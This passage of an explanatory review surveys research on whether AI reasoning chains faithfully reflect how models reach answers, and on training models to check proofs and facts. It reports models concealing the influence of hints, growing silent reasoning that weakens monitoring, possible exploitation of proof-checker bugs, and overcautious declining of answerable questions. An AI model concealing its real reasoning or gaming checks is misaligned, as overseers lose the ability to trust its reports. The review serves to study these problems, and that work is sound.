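In the best-known early study, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options in multiple-choice questions. Models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention the cause. Mehta's *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises that study and the 2023 work in which Lanham and colleagues edited and truncated chains of thought.

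In 2025, Anthropic applied the hint test to reasoning models, which write much longer chains of thought. For many combinations of model and hint, the model mentioned the hint in only 1% to 20% of the cases in which it used it, according to a summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

Later results are more mixed. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted answer over the right one. In 11.8% of these cases (about 1,240), the model did not acknowledge the hint in either its thinking or the answer text that a user would normally read.

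A reader who saw only the answer, and not the thinking, would have missed more than half of the cases in which a model acknowledged the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged it in both their thinking and their answer 58.8% of the time. With hints that Young classifies as unethical, they mentioned the hint only in their thinking 62.7% of the time. A verifier that receives the explanation from the final answer is therefore checking a different text from the one the model wrote while working.

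The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledgment. In *Lie to Me* (2026), an AI judge rated 69.7% of responses faithful, while a combination of text matching and another model rated 82.6% faithful. For hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people, the two methods differed by 43 points. Differences of 10 or 20 points between separate hint studies may therefore come from how the responses were judged. Differences between models seem to be larger. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites Young's results for 12 open models, which range from 39.7% to 89.9%. In those results, training method predicted faithfulness better than parameter count did.

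A hint test also covers only one influence, which the researcher chose in advance. A chain that leaves out the hint is incomplete, but its other steps may still have affected the answer. A model can also occasionally choose the hinted option through its own mistake. Comparing its answers with and without the hint helps distinguish such mistakes from the hint's influence.

### Edited and truncated chains

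Researchers can test the chain's influence more directly by editing it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers insert a false thought into the model's reasoning. In one example, the thought is that the model should leave Einstein out of its answer because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. A more extreme version gives hatred of humans as the reason. The researchers then check whether the model leaves Einstein out and whether it admits why.

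The inserted thoughts affected the answers, so the models were using the text in their chains of thought, but their explanations of the answers left out this influence. A chain can therefore affect an answer even when the model's explanation of that answer is unfaithful.

The effect of an edit may also depend on where it falls in the chain. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a test that corrupts individual steps and measures how much this changes the model's preference for its answer over the alternatives. The effect disappeared 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. A check may therefore come too late to change the answer, because a model usually writes it near the end.

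But Iwase and colleagues found that the last part of a chain can matter a great deal, since having the model rewrite it often changed a wrong answer. Corrupting one late step tests something different, because it leaves the rest of the chain in place, and the model may have stated its answer several times by then. Rewriting the ending lets the model abandon that answer. It seems safest to conclude that a late check can change an answer, but that the answer is often mostly settled by then.

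Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the model gives the same answer, it didn't need the content of the reasoning. It may still be using the extra computation that the text provides, since filler alone improved factual recall in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

Another method, which *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* attributes to Tutek and colleagues (2025), edits the model instead of the text. It makes the model unlearn the content of a single reasoning step and then tests whether the answer changes. This avoids inserting an obviously corrupted line that the model might detect. But unlearning a fact could also affect the answer by a route that the original chain didn't use.

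### Counterfactual questions

A chain of thought usually implies how the model would answer a different question. If the model answered "no" because of Ada's age, it should answer "yes" when given an earlier birth year. Pres and colleagues treat faithfulness as agreement between a model's description of itself and its behaviour on other inputs. In one of their examples, a model says it would refuse one request but not another. Giving it both requests shows whether the statement is true.

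The method can also test whether an irrelevant detail affects the answer. A researcher can ask the same question twice, changing only the opinion the user expresses. If the answer changes to match the opinion, the opinion is part of the cause, even if the reasoning in both chains looks sound. Reading either chain alone would not show this influence.

Pres and colleagues distinguish two ways to fix a mismatch between a model's description and its behaviour. A developer can train the description to match what the model does, or train the model to do what it describes. Both would raise a score for agreement. In the professor example, the first would produce an honest chain that states "I chose yes because the professor did", but the answer would still be wrong. The second would train the model to ignore the professor, which would fix the answer.

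Counterfactual tests are also limited because the model writes a new chain for each version of the question, so its answer to the 1999 version comes from a different run. If that answer changes as predicted, the model is sensitive to the birth year in general. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that the first chain reflected how the model reached its first answer.

### Voting and faithfulness

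Mehta tested whether sampling more chains makes reasoning more faithful as well as more accurate. Four models answered 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K with 1, 5 and 20 chains per problem. For each chain, Mehta also asked the model for the number alone. The chain scored 1 if its answer differed from this direct answer and 0 if the two matched, because Mehta reasoned that a chain that doesn't change the answer may be unnecessary.

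| Model | Accuracy: 1 chain | 5 chains | 20 chains | Faithfulness score: 1 chain | 5 chains | 20 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 0.270 | 0.891 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 0.440 | 0.476 | 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.0% | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.217 |

Claude's direct answers matched 73% of its chains in the one-chain condition but only 11% in the five-chain condition. A fault in collecting or reading the answers is a more likely explanation than Mehta's, which is that the model overthinks: extra deliberation changes its answers more often and makes some of them worse. Overthinking is unlikely because the model writes each chain separately, so the number of other chains can't affect it, and the request for a direct answer is the same each time.

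There are other signs of such a fault. A score of 74.3% isn't possible on 100 problems, so some results must be missing. GPT-4 scored 95.5% on a sample of GSM8K questions in 2023, so 78% for two much newer models looks suspiciously low. Mehta limited responses to 1,024 tokens and took the last number as the answer when none was clearly marked. A misread answer would usually differ from the direct answer, so it would both lower accuracy and raise the faithfulness score.

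One of Mehta's examples may be a case of this. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so the right answer is $10. The five recorded answers were 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10, so 12 won the vote. Mehta blames rounding, but rounding can't turn 10 into 12, and 12 is the hourly rate in the question.

The accuracy results are also weak. Only GPT-5.2's gain with five chains was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and Claude's drop could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.58).

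Even with clean data, this score would be hard to interpret as faithfulness. DeepSeek-v3.2 got 98% right with one chain, and its direct answers matched the chains' answers 56% of the time, so it could solve at least 54 of the 100 problems without written reasoning. The score counts nearly all the chains for those problems as unfaithful, including any whose steps the model followed. For an accurate model, the score mostly measures how often it fails without written reasoning.

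### Checking a chain that didn't produce the answer

Checking an unfaithful chain tests only the written text and may miss what caused the answer. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to answer "yes" to the question about Ada. If the question gives her birth year as 2003, the chain must contain a mistake to reach that answer, and a check for contradictions has a good chance of finding it. If the model must recall the birth year from memory, it can write 2000 and repeat Chain B, but this time the false premise appears because it fits the professor's answer. The check will pass every step, and nothing in the text will show the professor's influence.

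Correcting such a chain may not help either. If the model didn't get its answer from the faulty step, it can incorporate the correction and write different reasoning for the same conclusion, as in VeriCoT's three published revisions.

Filtering answers by checking their chains depends less on faithfulness. On the ProofWriter puzzles, answers whose chains passed VeriCoT's check were right more often than the rest, which is useful whether or not the chains caused the answers. But this advantage may not carry over to new conditions. A model that adopts whatever answer a professor suggests will give right answers and write valid chains on a test where the professors are right. Its chains would look as good as those of a model that works the answers out, but the two models would behave differently when a professor was wrong.

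### Reasoning that is not written down

Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that several of the properties oversight depends on are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

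One of the tests used mathematics problems that the model had to answer without showing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without writing the steps down to lower perplexity in the base model, meaning better text prediction before any further training. Some architectural changes also improve this ability. If better prediction is enough to increase unwritten reasoning, developers will tend to get more of it whenever they build a stronger base model, whether or not they want it.

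The same OpenAI study measures how well models can control what they write in their chains of thought, and finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. A model with more control might be able to write the checking steps requested in a review prompt without using them to reach its answer. The researchers describe both measures as imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model.

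A model that can solve a problem silently may still use its chain when it writes one, just as people who can multiply 14 by 6 in their heads may still use the figures they have put on paper. But the AISI result does mean that the chain is now optional for more problems. An easy arithmetic question is a poor test of whether GPT-6 Astra needs its written steps. Faithfulness tests are likely to be more informative on problems well beyond its unwritten ability, where it must get some help from the text. Scores on Mehta's kind of test will fall as silent reasoning improves, even if models use their chains exactly as before.

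A person or a program can still judge a written proof on its own merits, because its validity does not depend on how it was produced. A model could guess a theorem, or work it out silently, and write the proof afterwards. When Huang, Tang and colleagues reread proofs that models had flagged as faulty, they could confirm the errors from the text without knowing how the author or the checker had worked.

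This works best when the question supplies everything the proof needs. If Ada's birth year is in the question, a valid subtraction proves that she was 16 in 2019, even if the model chose "no" for a bad reason. If a model gives an answer with no working, only the answer itself can be tested, for example by putting a solution into the original equation.

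## Training experiments that reward checking

Developers usually train reasoning models on mathematics by rewarding final answers that match known ones, regardless of the reasoning behind them. In the example about Ada, Chain C would earn the full reward despite its wrong birth year, and a careful chain with the same answer would earn no more. Checking increases the reward only when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and Kang and colleagues found that most reflections don't change the answer.

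Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, note that many mathematical tasks require a proof, which has no final number to compare with a reference answer. They also report that models trained on final answers often declare faulty proofs valid, even when the errors are obvious. They therefore trained one model to find flaws in proofs, then rewarded another for writing proofs that passed the first model's checks.

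### A verifier for proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Shao and colleagues began with the verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and one with a fatal error or gap scored 0. The verifier had to list the flaws it found and then predict the score. If it followed the required format, its reward was:

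reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

Under this formula, if the experts gave a proof 0, the verifier earns the full reward for predicting 0, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier, also using experts' marks, to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by this judgement. The average quality of the first verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of that rise is to be expected, because the second verifier measured the quality as well as helping to set the reward.

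They then trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. The generator could use the verifier's criticism, but this training didn't make it a good judge of its own work. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

So Shao and colleagues made honest grading part of the generator's reward:

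reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the generator's grade matches the verifier's and the flaws it reports are real. The table applies the formula to a few cases, assuming full marks for the written assessment:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
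| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator with a flawed proof earns more reward by reporting the flaw than by not reporting it, and still more by fixing it before answering. But training compares the generator's grade for its own proof with the verifier's, so if the verifier misses a flaw and scores the proof 1, a generator that reports the flaw loses up to 0.24 in reward.

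The verifier also had to improve as the proofs did. In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs without human help by running many checks on each one. It gave a proof a low score only if the second verifier confirmed enough of the reported flaws, and a score of 1 only if no check found a genuine flaw. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

### What repeated refinement achieved

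Shao and colleagues tested the finished model on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote a proof, assessed it, and revised it until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit on attempts. Average proof scores improved substantially as the limit rose from one attempt to eight. When the model picked the best of 32 proofs by its own grades, the chosen proofs scored well above the average. The project's own verifier assigned the scores, so this test would not detect any kind of error that both the verifier and the generator miss.

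Human experts marked the hardest tests. For these, the model started with 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it solved 11 of 12 problems completely and scored 118 out of 120, compared with a top human score of 90.

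The published results make it hard to tell how much of this success comes from training the model to check, because they don't include a generator trained without self-assessment and given the same amount of computation. The model's grades seem useful for deciding which proofs to trust, since the solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks. On the unsolved problems, the generator could usually identify real flaws in its own work.

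### Training a model only to check

To separate solving from checking, Chen and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps each. They rewarded one version for solving mathematics problems and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were right, on batches with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, the average length of a solution, and accuracy at judging solutions written by a different model:

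| Model | Solving: trained to solve | Trained to check | Tokens: trained to solve | Trained to check | Judging: untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, training to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's judging accuracy and lowered the 3B model's. Training to judge improved problem-solving about as much as training to solve did, and led to shorter solutions. In the 7B model, however, training to solve raised judging accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge. Chen and colleagues didn't test anything larger, so the failure of solving practice to improve judging may be mainly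 a problem of small models.

The researchers think the solutions got shorter because the model learned to check when it had reason to and stopped making perfunctory checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in partly written solutions to 1,545 problems and asked each model to continue. The model trained to check solutions recovered from the mistakes more often than both the untrained model and the one trained to solve problems.

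Training the 1.5B model to check improved its judgement, but this helped voting only slightly. Adding the trained model's verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 on an olympiad set, and made no difference on a third set. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one more question out of 30. Adding the untrained model's verdicts had no clear benefit and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on one set.

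Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best overall. Compared with training only to solve, average accuracy rose from 20.2% to 22.7% for the 1.5B model, from 28.5% to 29.4% for the 3B and from 38.9% to 40.3% for the 7B. Alternating takes extra computation. Mixing both objectives into every step was less effective and lowered the 7B model's accuracy to 37.2%.

Unlike in DeepSeekMath-V2, Chen and colleagues labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the reference, so a solution like Chain C would count as correct. Their models learned to predict whether an answer was right, which isn't quite the same as whether the reasoning was valid. The labels also brought outside information into training, so the limit on what a fixed model can gain by rereading its own work doesn't apply.

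### Rewarding the chain itself

Another approach rewards a property of the reasoning directly. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) defines two such properties.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its chain. The researchers cut the chain after each token, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability it gives to the answer it eventually chose. For a chain of T tokens:

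CIR = (1/T) × the sum, for k = 1 to T, of JS(p(k), p(T))

p(k) is the probability of that answer after k tokens, and p(T) is its probability after the whole chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If the model already assigned "no" a probability near 1 before it wrote anything about Ada's age, CIR is close to zero.

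Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the chain. The researchers delete the answer from the text and ask GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two attempts agree and 0 if they don't. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a chain can pass with steps missing.

When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle with rewards only for correct answers, CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. The most extreme case was a Llama model trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki. By the end of training, its whole chain of thought was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

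A likely reason is that the models didn't need to write anything down for these puzzles. Yu and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-3B to answer with no reasoning at all. On the tasks where both measures had ended low, this copy scored about 5 points higher on average than the one that wrote chains. On the remaining tasks, the copy that wrote chains scored 18 points higher. Rewarding answers can also improve the chains when a task is hard enough to need them. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, without any reward for the reasoning.

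Yu and colleagues then added CIR or SR to the reward. Each addition generally raised both measures, while accuracy stayed close to that of the model rewarded for answers alone. Three more runs with the CIR reward gave the same result. Rewarding a measure can be expected to raise it, and a model could raise its SR score by copying the question into its chain. The researchers therefore tried a stricter version of SR that deletes any restatement of the question, and the improvement remained.

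Feng and colleagues got a similar result when they rewarded chains for passing VeriCoT's check. More chains passed, but accuracy barely changed. Neither CIR nor SR tests whether a step is true. Chain B could score well on both because its answer depends on the birth year and a reader can follow the argument.

Accuracy did improve when the model first learned from worked examples. For eight tasks on which CIR and SR had fallen close to zero, Yu and colleagues trained the model on reasoning from o3-mini, without the final answers, before reinforcement learning. With no examples, accuracy stalled at about 30% during reinforcement learning. With more examples, it reached roughly 50% to 63%, and CIR and SR rose too. The examples showed the model how to do the tasks, whereas the CIR and SR rewards gave it no new information about them.

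### Why mathematics is a favourable case

A mathematical problem states its premises, so a valid proof settles it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, someone writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small computer program called the kernel checks it and accepts or rejects it.

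The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified it as correct within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of these checkers needed less than 28 minutes.

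Sutherland also listed every assumption behind the result and found only Lean's three standard axioms. A chain of thought about the world can't rest on axioms alone. A similar list for Chain B would include "Ada was born in 2000", which no kernel could verify.

Even in Lean, people have to check that the program proved the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A false statement will never get a valid proof, so a greater risk is a valid proof of something other than the advertised theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and in around 38 of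 them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two separate tools confirmed that the new proof proved exactly that statement.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI would exploit a bug to avoid writing a real proof, although Breitner hadn't seen one do so unless asked. Breitner responded by writing a checker and formally proving that it can't accept a false result, and the community used it to check Alpöge's proof.

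DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier offers no such guarantee, but it can read ordinary prose, which Lean can't.

### Training models to check facts

Chen and colleagues trained and tested their models only on mathematics, and they leave open whether the benefits extend to other subjects. Researchers who train models to check facts have generally had to supply the facts from an outside source.

In *MARCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to check its answers against documents. One model plays three roles. It answers a question from the documents, splits the answer into separate claims with a question for each, and then answers those questions from the documents without seeing its original answer. This resembles factored Chain-of-Verification, but with documents in place of the model's memory. The reward is 0 if every claim matches the new answers and −1 otherwise. Li and colleagues concentrated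 on numbers, which models often misquote. They report that the training substantially reduced hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B and made it competitive with leading closed models on several benchmarks.

This reward teaches a model to read the documents carefully, not to remember facts better. An answer that repeats an error in the documents earns the full reward. Under the formula as written, an answer that makes no claims also earns it.

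Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used known answers and documents during training, but tested recall without them. On short questions, a right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned nothing. With those rewards, guessing pays if the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. These are the results when the reward ignored the chain of thought:

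| Model | Question set | Right: before | After | Wrong: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | TriviaQA | 36.5% | 43.3% | 61.5% | 26.9% |
| MiMo-7B | SimpleQA | 1.9% | 1.9% | 51.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | TriviaQA | 33.7% | 41.2% | 65.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 2.7% | 0.7% | 70.6% | 5.0% |

Wrong answers fell sharply on every benchmark, but right answers rose only on TriviaQA, where the models had trained on other questions from the same dataset. On SimpleQA, which tests more obscure facts, the models learned to decline but gained no knowledge. MiMo-7B's wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped within the first 40 training steps, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only after that.

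For longer answers, an AI judge split each response into claims and compared them with documents that the model in training couldn't see. With training that also checked a summary of the chain, Qwen3-4B's answers on FactScore, a test that asks for biographies, went from an average of 16.6 claims to 8.0, and the share of true claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%. Multiplying these figures gives about 4.8 true claims per answer before training and 6.1 after it, while false ones fell from about 11.8 to 1.9, so the higher share of true claims didn't come only from cutting false ones. MiMo-7B's true claims fell from about 3.8 to 3.1 per answer. Both results come from only 100 prompts.

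Wang and colleagues also tried checking every claim in the chain of thought. This helped when the model had a document to work from, but made its answers worse on LongFact, where it had to rely on memory. They suggest that the judge counted tentative ideas as errors even when the model later corrected them. A reward like this can discourage a model from writing down doubtful claims, which it has to do before it can check and reject them in the text.

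Altinisik and colleagues trained models to test their own draft answers. Their training examples contained false drafts, and imitating those could teach the model false facts, so they kept the false passages as context but didn't train the model to reproduce them. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on TriviaQA was about 4 percentage points higher with this method than when it was trained on the whole text.

The benefit partly carried over to three question sets that the training hadn't used. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by 6 to 10 points, about as much as on TriviaQA. But it was overcautious more often, declining 11% to 18% of the questions it could evidently answer, compared with about 6% on TriviaQA. These were questions it had answered correctly either before or after training.

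Training examples from one model family didn't work well for another. Trained on its own examples, Gemma-2-9B declined 15.3% of TriviaQA questions. Trained on examples from Qwen2.5-7B, it declined only 1.5% and gave nearly as many wrong answers as before. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that each family represents uncertainty differently, so examples based on Qwen's uncertainty can't train Gemma to decline when it is uncertain.
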